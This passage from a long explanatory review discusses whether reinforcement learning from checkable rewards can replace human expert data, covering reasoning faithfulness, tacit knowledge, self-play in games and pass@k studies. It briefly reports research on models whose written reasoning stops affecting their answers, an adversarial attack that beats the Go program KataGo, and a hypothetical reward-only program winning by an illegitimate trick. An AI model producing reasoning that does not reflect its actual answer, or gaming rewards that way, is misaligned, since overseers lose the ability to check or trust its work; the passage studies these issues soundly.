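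Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested what happens to a model's reasoning when training rewards only its answers. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with about 3 billion weights, on 40 kinds of automatically checked problems and measured two properties of its reasoning before and after.

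- Causal importance is the extent to which the answer depends on the written reasoning. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off at successive points and made the model answer immediately. They compared the probability of its eventual answer at each point with the probability after the full reasoning. If the two are already equal near the start, the rest of the reasoning had little effect on the answer.
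- Sufficiency is whether another reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. After deleting the answer itself, they gave the reasoning to a stronger language model, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning passed if the stronger model gave the same answer both times.

Training generally improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was close to zero on 18 tasks, meaning the model had in effect settled on an answer before writing any reasoning.

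Yu and colleagues suspected that the model did not need written reasoning for these tasks, so they trained another copy to answer directly. On the tasks where both measures had ended low, the direct version did about as well or better. In matrix problems, for example, the reasoning often shrank to a vague plan while accuracy improved. In advanced geometry, the model wrote out slopes and line equations, and both measures rose. They also rose reliably on tasks where training had improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. The objection is therefore more serious for tasks with shortcuts than for problems that a model can solve only by working through them. R1-Zero's long solutions to competition problems may well be of the second kind, but the experiments cannot confirm this because they used much smaller models that had already learned to follow instructions.

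Training the model on a small set of high-quality worked solutions before reinforcement learning substantially improved both measures, but it reintroduced a small number of expert traces. Yu and colleagues also improved both measures without expert traces by adding rewards for causal importance and sufficiency to the reward for a correct answer. This matched the accuracy of ordinary training. Neither measure requires every step to be valid, and a solution can pass the sufficiency test with steps missing. The added rewards make the reasoning more useful to a person who wants to check it, but the person still has to check it.

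### How developers use the method in 2026

R1 quickly changed how developers train reasoning models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who called the model "quite influential". Lambert's list of reports from 2025 includes Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open replication of reinforcement learning from a base model, and Magistral, which Mistral trained by reinforcement learning alone.

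The most capable open models now use a more elaborate procedure. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained with reinforcement learning for general tasks, coding and agentic work (tasks that take many steps with software tools). According to the research notes *Kimi K3*, by Diogenes / Oratis, Moonshot began with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning to train nine specialists, each for a particular domain and amount of reasoning, and finally combined their skills in one model.

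Other developers do much the same. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Kuaishou gave each of five coding specialists its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merged them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, describes twelve specialists and practice scenarios built for coding, office work and conversations that involve tools.

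*IQuest-Q1* (2026) gives the formula for the merging step, called on-policy distillation. The student model writes a response, and a specialist model in the relevant field calculates the probability it would have given each token. The token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the specialist's probability to the student's. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the score is log 2, or about +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the score is about −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. The student gets a score for every token instead of one score at the end, and no person has to demonstrate or grade anything.

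Supervised fine-tuning is therefore still used after R1-Zero, but its examples need not come from human experts. Lambert writes that reasoning models are commonly built either with a large run of reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on the output of a model that has already had one. OpenThoughts, a public collection on his list, contains 1.2 million examples from an existing reasoning model.

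Generated reasoning has also entered earlier stages of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists mathematical reasoning, code reasoning and fine-tuning examples among the pretraining data. Later training stages include synthesized "developer thoughts" and synthesized tasks for reinforcement learning. A base model trained on such material has already been exposed to many worked solutions, so repeating the R1-Zero experiment on it would provide weaker evidence about whether a model can do without them.

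Training still uses human preferences where no verifier exists. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training recipe that uses no new human annotation, but one stage improves open-ended answers using scores from a publicly available reward model. The human judgments behind that reward model still influence the result. Google and Anthropic also report using human preferences for their closed models.

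## The case that open-ended work still needs expert judgment

DeepSeek went back to human annotators for writing tasks because it had no reliable way to reward good writing automatically. Someone may yet invent one, but other researchers expect the problem to last because they think only people with the skill can tell good work from bad in law, medicine, history and much of science. Some sociologists of science hold this view, as do companies that sell expert data. Their case contains three separate arguments: that no procedure can check the work, that experts can't fully state what they know, and that a community of practitioners decides what counts as good. Each argument would justify a different kind of expert input.

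### Work that no procedure can check

Lambert wrote a few lines of code to check the sum of the primes below 20, but no developer can do the same for some of the questions experts face. If a lawyer advises a client to go to trial instead of settling and the client loses, the advice may still have been sound, since good strategies sometimes fail and nobody will ever see how the settlement would have turned out. A doctor explaining a cancer diagnosis has to be accurate, but also has to decide how much the patient can take in on the first day. Two historians can agree on every document a book cites and still disagree about whether it is a good book.

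*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) "inherently limited" to fields that have verifiers. The usual substitute, a reward model, covers open-ended tasks but is less reliable. Even small tasks can lack a verifier. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* gives the example of software that rewrites search queries for specialist documents. The quality of a rewrite is a matter of degree and depends on regulatory detail and an institution's own vocabulary, so only a specialist can judge it.

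Pareto, a company that supplies human data to AI labs, estimates in *90% of human expertise is not verifiable* that a fixed procedure could check only about 20 percent of an expert's routine work in mathematics and code. This figure and the one in the title are rough averages from the company's own projects, and it doesn't explain how it calculated them. Scale AI, another data supplier, replied to Silver and Sutton that learning from experience is "not the end of the era of human data" but a change in its form, toward interactive environments in which AI systems can practice. It argues that real signals of success are often rare, late or hard to interpret, and that accurate ones can be hard to get at all in professional fields. Both companies profit from demand for expert work, but their reasoning doesn't depend on their figures.

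Pareto argues that forcing a task into checkable form can strip out the expertise it was meant to test. The people writing the task add strict formatting and rigid criteria until a program can score the answer, and this "removes the decision points where expert judgment actually matters". For example, a request to advise an injured client might become a request to list the elements of negligence in a set order. A program can mark the list, but much of the lawyer's skill lay in deciding whether negligence was the right claim to bring. Pareto reports that dozens of projects meant to test expert reasoning ended up testing whether a model could follow instructions.

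An experiment in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports the general claim. Small language models were trained on different kinds of prompts, with either a verifier or a reward model scoring their answers. On open-ended tasks, models trained with a verifier stopped improving early, whatever prompts they were trained on. Further gains required a reward model, and they were larger when the prompts were more open-ended. But training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. The models answered in a single turn without extended reasoning, so larger reasoning models might behave differently.

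If the argument is sound, people still have to rate enough of the model's output to train a reward model. But they don't have to demonstrate the work, because raters can recognize answers better than those they could write. The lack of verifiers therefore justifies paying for ratings, but is a poor reason to pay for expert demonstrations.

Some researchers have tried to do without the verifier. *RLPR* (2025) uses the probability that the model itself assigns to a reference answer as the reward, so reasoning that raises this probability earns more. *Extending RLVR* instead turns open-ended material into multiple-choice questions. Both methods remove the checking program but still need a source for the answer key.

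Silver and Sutton would replace the ratings as well, using outcomes instead. A doctor choosing a drug for headaches uses judgment, and Pareto would presumably count the choice in its 90 percent, but the patient can report a week later whether the pain has gone. Work that requires judgment can still have results that anyone can measure later, so the share of work that needs expert ratings is probably well below Pareto's figure. Outcomes help much less with the lawyer's advice, because each case produces only one result, which may come years later and depends partly on luck. Human lawyers have trouble learning from such results too. The history book has no outcome separate from ratings, since sales and prizes record what readers and judges thought of it.

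### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

One way to reduce the number of expert ratings needed is to have experts write down once what good work looks like and let a model grade against that list. The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a reason to expect any such list to be incomplete. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called this unstated part tacit knowledge.

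Polanyi's examples in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) are mostly about recognition. He recounts that the British police built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but could use the resulting picture only as one clue among others. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognized the man only after seeing a film of him walking. Medical students read the symptoms of each disease in a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside.

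Polanyi explains this by distinguishing what a person attends to from what they rely on while doing so. A cyclist attends to the ride while relying on many small muscle movements, and would wobble if he tried to attend to those instead. A doctor attends to the disease while relying on signs she may not be able to list. Instructions work only if the learner can supply what they leave out. For example, the rule that a good explanation "responds to the patient's worry" helps only a grader who can already recognize worry.

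Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* quotes Polanyi's account of how people pass on tacit knowledge. An apprentice watches and imitates the master, and picks up rules that the master doesn't know he is following. This is the best argument for expert traces, since a record of skilled work may contain things that nobody could have written down as criteria. But ratings can carry tacit knowledge too, just as a witness who can't describe a face can still pick the man out of a lineup. Polanyi's argument would therefore show that a system needs traces or ratings to supply what written criteria leave out, but not that it needs traces in particular.

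The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, thinks Polanyi made the subject more mysterious than it is, and separates three kinds of tacit knowledge:

- Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realize what a newcomer needs to hear. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe scientists who tried to build a new type of laser from circuit diagrams. They naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept one lead short, which turned out to be what mattered, though some of the builders didn't know it.
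- Somatic tacit knowledge is the body's know-how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks people could in principle describe this kind as well.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and a person acquires it by living or working among its members. Collins says nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that a future genius might.

A machine may be able to acquire relational and somatic knowledge without an expert to state or demonstrate it. A patient experimenter could have found by trial and error that the laser needed a short lead, because the laser either fires or doesn't. Even Polanyi says that people know they have made the right muscular movements because the performance succeeds, and a robot can use the same signal.

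This reply has already been tested in chess. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that grandmasters see the board as a whole, in a way that nobody could fully explain, and wrongly predicted that no computer would beat one. Collins (2024) recounts in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that people had thought a computer could be certain of winning by calculation only if it followed the possible moves to the end of the game. Computers succeeded by looking a little further ahead than earlier programs had and estimating the strength of the positions reached, without reproducing whatever grandmasters did.

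AlphaZero then acquired skills that no expert could have stated, because no expert had them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its internal calculations for patterns that guided its plans. They kept patterns that another program could learn and that contained information missing from human games, and turned them into chess puzzles. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side, but AlphaZero moved its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, four top grandmasters found its moves more often. The sample is tiny, and the study measured improvement by agreement with AlphaZero, but it gives evidence that a program can develop its own expertise and pass some of it to people by example, much as Polanyi's master does.

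AlphaZero could do without expert knowledge because the rules of the game determine who won. A program learning to diagnose skin cancer could use biopsy results in a similar way, but there is no comparable test for whether an explanation is tactful. Experts' tacit knowledge is an obstacle for a machine learner only where their judgment is also the best available measure of success, so this argument adds little in fields that have a good verifier or where outcomes are known quickly.

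### Standards that a community sets

Collective tacit knowledge is a harder case, because the group's judgment is part of what makes the work good. Collins writes that a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot decide how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Similarly, a martial artist could win by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but other martial artists would not count it as a proper win. A program rewarded only for beating opponents might well learn to use the bat. It could practice alone indefinitely without learning that this is wrong, because nothing in the fight would show it.

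In an example from Collins and Thorne, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard method of detection. One of them said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper", but they decided not to follow it up because they had never heard of the journal or the author, and the paper resembled a familiar type of attack on relativity. Physicists learn to make such judgments largely by talking within small groups of colleagues, where language models have not been present.

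Proponents of this argument acknowledge its limits. Collins grants that self-play is the "undisputed champion" at games with complete rules. Collins and Thorne also concede what they call hypernormal science, in which researchers agree so completely on procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology. They are less convincing when they attribute language models' apparent gains in intelligence mainly to changes in what people have written. R1-Zero became far better at competition problems during reinforcement learning, although the text its base model had learned from stayed the same.

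Where the argument applies, it shows only that someone must set the standard and keep it up to date. AlphaZero couldn't have discovered the rules of chess by playing itself, so people had to supply them once. A profession's standards are harder to supply because they change and nobody has written them all down. But a system might learn them without expert traces or ratings of its own work if it could see the community's verdicts on other work.

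Journals' acceptance decisions are a public record of expert judgment. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had accepted a paper from its question and theory, with the methods, results and names removed. On 120 management papers, where guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, the majority vote of a panel of journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6 percent of the time and the best trained model 59.2 percent. Eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1 percent, even though their instructions included criteria derived from experts. This fits Polanyi's view that criteria leave out much of a standard.

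The comparison is a little unfair to the editors. Each paper received only about three ratings, and the editors couldn't see the methods and results they would normally weigh. The trained model had also learned from 4,479 labeled examples. More importantly, experts had sorted the journals into tiers, and other experts had chosen the papers in those journals. The model needed no new ratings of its own work because it had learned from many earlier expert judgments.

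In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had been cited more. Citations, which researchers produce in the ordinary course of their work, provided an automatic check. The best model was right on 82.7 percent of pairs, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6 percent. Although it had trained only on citations, it also chose the paper with the better peer-review scores in 88.5 percent of pairs from a machine-learning conference. A smaller version then provided the reward for training a model to propose research ideas. A panel of three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the untrained version in 81.5 percent of cases, but nobody tested whether the ideas worked.

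These results weaken the claim that a machine can't learn a community's standards from written records. But the records show only what a field has valued so far, and those standards change. Collins and Thorne object that physicists would not want to replace their judgment with statistics of this kind, which would rule out radical ideas from the start. A wild idea can get attention if its author has earned respect, as when physicists gave a hearing to Joe Weber's claim that his gravitational-wave detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed. A model could keep up with changing standards only if people continued to make new judgments, and if reviewers began to rely on the model, those judgments would partly reflect its output.

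Silver and Sutton also suggest having users report how satisfied they are. This works where the users set the standard, as with the taste of a cake. But a patient can say whether an explanation was clear and kind, and usually not whether it was correct. A reader can enjoy a history book without noticing that it misuses its sources.

Collins and Thorne imagine placing a language model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their spoken conversations, as Collins did for 45 years. They expect that the model, like Collins, would still lack a prior general apprenticeship in physics. With both the conversations and the apprenticeship, a model might learn the physicists' standard without any of them writing an example or rating an answer for it, though the physicists would still set that standard.

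## Why self-play works in some games and not in others

AlphaZero did not have to learn any community's standards, because checkmate wins a chess game whether or not other players approve of the moves. Chess and Go also suit self-play because each has two players with directly opposed interests, both players can see the whole board, and the rules never change. A computer can score a finished game with almost no computation, and nobody can dispute the result. Researchers have also tried self-play in games that lack some of these features. Self-play programs beat professionals at poker despite the hidden cards, but cooperating with people is much harder for them.

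### A guarantee against any opponent

A two-player game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value, v:

max(x) min(y) E(x, y) = min(y) max(x) E(x, y) = v

Here x is the first player's strategy, y is the second player's, and E is the first player's average score. Either strategy may include random choices. The left side is the highest average the first player can guarantee, even against an opponent who knows the strategy and makes the best possible reply. The middle is the lowest average the second player can hold the first player to. Von Neumann showed that these two values are equal. A strategy that guarantees v is an equilibrium strategy.

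Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who picks each option a third of the time scores ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) = 0 on average against rock. The average is also 0 against paper, scissors or any mixture, so no opponent can beat this player in the long run. However, the player only breaks even against someone who always picks rock, while a player who knew of that habit could win every time by picking paper.

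Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) that sound self-play methods approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, so in a balanced game the program should not lose on average, whoever it plays. This guarantee is why AlphaZero could do without human opponents. A game may have several equilibrium strategies, but each guarantees the game's value, v, so it does not matter which one self-play finds.

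### Large games and hidden weaknesses

The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but a program may not find it in a reasonable time. In StarCraft II, a player commands many units at once, and a program that begins with random orders will rarely find a good combination. DeepMind therefore first trained AlphaStar on records of human games. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another battle game, relied instead on rewards that experts had designed.

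Human data may be only a shortcut in such games. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this on Diplomacy, a board game of war and alliances in Europe. Players write orders for all their units, often choosing from more than 10²⁰ combinations, and reveal them simultaneously. In the no-press version, they may not talk. The program, DORA, searched for new moves by changing the orders of a few neighboring units in combinations that already worked. It learned a two-player variant, France against Austria, without human games or specially designed rewards. In 26 games against top players, it averaged 87 percent of the points, or 78 percent after an adjustment for luck.

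DORA was still far from an equilibrium. A program that the researchers trained specifically to beat it won about 86 percent of the time against its strongest version. Go programs have a similar weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained an adversary through many games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is usually above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

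The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which is more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. With 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90 percent of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without computer help.

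KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. This stopped the original adversary, but further training produced an adversary that won again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested more of this training and two other defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The table gives the win rates of new adversaries. The first row is from Wang and colleagues, and the rest are from Tseng and colleagues.

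| Defense | Simulations per move by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused KataGo's weakness, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning is unlikely to probe a weakness they share. Human games might not have fixed the problem, since professionals had used KataGo for years, apparently without finding the weakness, and a machine found it. KataGo lacked a variety of opponents, which other programs might supply. But the result means that beating experts, the usual final check on a game program, is weak evidence that the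 program has no serious faults.

### Two drivers on one road

The guarantee no longer holds when players have to cooperate. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each keeps left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each scores 1. Otherwise they crash and each scores 0.

A program that learns which side of the road to drive on by practicing with a copy of itself can settle on left or right, and scores a perfect 1 either way. In a country where everyone keeps right, it scores 1 if it learned right and 0 if it learned left. If training runs settle on each side equally often, the average score there is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, although every run looked perfect during training. A few seconds of watching local traffic would fix this, but more computing power would not, because nothing in the game indicates which country the program will drive in.

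### Hanabi and the problem of strangers

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They exchange a limited number of hints and try to play the cards of each color in order, for a maximum score of 25. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 programs with a leading self-play method. The programs averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 with one another. In one mismatched pair, a program hinted at a color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

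Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, changes what training maximizes. Let J be the average score of two partners with strategies π¹ and π²:

- Self-play maximizes J(π¹, π²).
- Other-Play maximizes the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over every relabeling φ that leaves the game unchanged.

In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colors, so a private code based on blue stops working. In a simpler game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play picks one of the nine. A stranger who also picks one of the nine will match it only a ninth of the time, so the average reward is 0.11. Other-Play picks the tenth lever and gets 0.9 with any partner who reasons the same way.

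Other-Play raised the Hanabi score between separately trained programs from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 with an extra training task added. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two programs, averaging 15.75 points with the best Other-Play program and 9.15 with a self-play program. That self-play program had averaged 20.99 with separately trained programs of the same design, so a program's score with other programs is a poor guide to its score with people.

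Other-Play can't solve the drivers' problem. Swapping left and right leaves the game unchanged, so either choice averages 0.5. Other-Play helps only when something in the game distinguishes one choice from the rest, as with the odd lever.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes another way to avoid private codes. The method starts with a player that uses no conventions and takes a hint to mean only what it states, then builds up more elaborate play in steps. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) compared it with other methods in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. Their test partners were programs that had learned to imitate human play from 101,096 two-player games, then improved through self-play while staying close to human style.

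| Training method | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.04 |
| Practice with an imitator of human players | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Practice with an imitator of human players | 101,096 | 22.59 |

Off-Belief Learning, which used no human data, did better than the best method that used a small amount and came within about 1.6 points of the method that used the full collection. This is the strongest evidence here that self-play can do without human data even in cooperative games. However, the partners were imitations of people, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that games with real people are still needed to validate these imitations.

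### Diplomacy with seven players

Full Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Only one player can win outright, but an attack often needs the support of a neighbor's unit, and the support order must match the attack exactly. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3 percent of the points.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA from scratch on this version too. One DORA playing with six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, averaged 11.0 percent, while one SearchBot playing with six DORAs averaged only 1.1 percent. DORA's strategy was evidently strong when the other players shared it. Even two separately trained versions of DORA did badly together, each averaging 3 to 8 percent among six copies of the other.

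For a later program, Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues kept self-play but added a penalty for moving away from human habits:

U = u − λD(π, τ)

Here u is the expected score, τ is a model that imitates human players, D measures how far the program's strategy π is from τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. After enough planning, the probability of a move becomes proportional to τ · exp(Q/λ), where Q is the move's expected score. Suppose people choose move A 10 percent of the time and move B 90 percent, but A is better, with a Q of 0.20 against 0.15. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives A a probability of about 15 percent; with λ at 0.01, about 94 percent. During planning, Diplodocus modeled players as having different values of λ, but it chose its own moves with a low λ, so it could account for other players' human habits without copying their mistakes.

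In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, the two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 percent and ranked first and third among players with at least five games. DORA averaged 13 percent and ranked 32nd of 43. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but its advantage over DORA is clear. Human data at the start of training was not enough to keep a program's play human-like, since one that began with a human-like strategy drifted away from it during unrestricted self-play. That program averaged 15 percent in a mixed field of programs where Diplodocus averaged 28 to 29.

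Programs that play Diplomacy used to learn mainly by imitating people. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained theirs on more than 150,000 human games. Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, played the version with written negotiation. It combined a planning algorithm with a language model trained on human dialogue, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, describe its performance as human-level.

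The Diplomacy programs needed human games to learn what other players would expect, whereas AlphaStar needed them to help find good moves in StarCraft II. For learning what players expect, the games of ordinary players may be more useful than those of a few experts.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work among copies of the same program but are incompatible with human drivers. They added a penalty for departing from 30 minutes of recorded human driving, 2,500 times less data than comparable imitation methods use. The resulting program coordinated with recorded human drivers it had not seen in training. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes programs that trained without human driving data on a map of Tartu, Estonia. These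 programs almost always turned from the correct lane, but they ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

Self-play also taught a driving program to recover from a position near the edge of the road. Expert drivers rarely get into that position, so their records contain few examples of getting out of it. In a test in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the self-play program slowed down and steered back into its lane, while a program trained by imitation drifted off the road.

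### Language models that play each other

A language model already knows many human conventions from its training text, such as which side of the road people drive on in France, but it can know a convention without being able to play by it. In the Hanabi tests, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 points with the imitation players, and 9.91 after the researchers described the players' conventions in its instructions. Both scores are far below Off-Belief Learning's 21.04, though R1 had no special training for Hanabi and played only 100 games.

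Most work on language-model self-play has a different goal, which is to use games as practice for reasoning. In SPIRAL, one model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker. Liu and colleagues adjust the reward for each role, since the first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage:

A = R − b

The reward R is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training subtracts b, the recent average reward for that game and role. If the first player has been averaging 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this adjustment, the models gradually stopped writing reasoning after 200 training steps.

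Training on the three games raised a 4-billion-parameter base model's average on eight reasoning tests from 34.0 to 44.5 percent, although the training included no mathematics or science problems. Imitating 25,000 game records from a larger model raised the average to only 39.7. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4. SPIRAL used no expert traces, ratings or reference answers, but it began with pretrained models, and people supplied the games. Such a small poker game seems unlikely to have taught much mathematics, so the model may have been learning to make better use of what it had learned in pretraining.

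*Stratagem* (2026) objects that SPIRAL rewards only winning, and so has no way to favor reasoning that would be useful outside the game. It adds one and reports notable gains on competition problems. *MARSHAL* (2025) included cooperative games and reports that the skills carried over to teams of language models, but its games had only two players, and it describes larger groups as a significantly harder problem. Neither result shows that a model can learn an unfamiliar human convention through self-play.

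### A test with unfamiliar people

A system that learned human conventions without human data or human partners would settle the matter. The two-driver example shows that this is impossible for a purely arbitrary custom, but some conventions have reasons behind them. Taking a Hanabi hint at face value works because the rules make every hint true, and a program could discover that on its own.

The closest evidence comes from *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), by Jha, Carvalho and colleagues. They trained programs with a single partner across a vast number of computer-generated cooperative tasks, without human data. The programs then worked better with people than programs trained by competing methods did. Jha and colleagues think the variety of tasks encouraged general norms of cooperation that would be useful with many partners. However, beating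 other programs is a lower standard than matching a human teammate. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), teams of a person and a program generally scored lower than teams of programs in the cooking game Overcooked, partly because some of the people had less experience with it.

A decisive test would train a program without human text, games or partners, stop its learning, and then pair it with experienced strangers in Hanabi or seven-player Diplomacy. If it did as well as a human newcomer to the group who knew the usual conventions, those conventions would have to follow largely from the game itself. The test should include two groups with conflicting customs, because a program that suited only one of them might have been lucky. Learning should stop before play because a program that kept learning might adapt to both groups by learning from people.

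## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or brings out what human text supplied

SPIRAL's model scored higher on reasoning tests after practicing only poker, perhaps because it made better use of what it had learned in pretraining. The same could explain the large gains of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the AIME mathematics contest. If reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only makes a model reliable at what its base model could already do occasionally, it saves developers the cost of expert traces, but human text still limits what the model can do. If RLVR adds abilities, developers could raise that limit with more computing power and no additional human text.

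### Pass@k and the first success

The dispute began in April 2025, when *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 shows how reliably a model solves problems, and pass@256 gives an idea of which problems it can solve at all.

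Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy figure. Researchers therefore usually make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate for each problem:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. Suppose a model attempts a problem 10 times and is right twice. Of the 120 ways to choose three attempts, 56 contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 0.49 here and is too low on average. The model's score on a test is the average pass@k over all the problems.

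The base model's success rate also determines whether reinforcement learning can start, since GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that 64 attempts include a success is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴, or about 0.6 percent. If it solves the problem once in 100 attempts, the chance is 47 percent.

Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem with Q, a programming language for financial databases that is rare in public code. Their 7-billion-parameter model had seen Q code in pretraining but solved none of the test problems. After ordinary GRPO, it wrote valid Q 89 percent of the time but solved only 5.0 percent of the problems. The researchers then put two solved examples before about half the practice problems and gradually phased them out. The resulting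 model solved 26.3 percent of the test problems without examples. The examples came from a collection of just 50 verified programs and apparently helped by giving the model early successes.

### Evidence that the ability was already there

Yue and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Other groups had trained most of these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

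They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it along the way. The table gives percentages.

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
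| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more reliable but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve in 256 attempts. This is probably because training concentrates probability on solutions that have already worked, so unusual approaches that would have solved a few more problems become too rare to appear. On AIME 2024, a trained Qwen model solved 19 of the 30 problems, while its base model solved the same 19 and four others.

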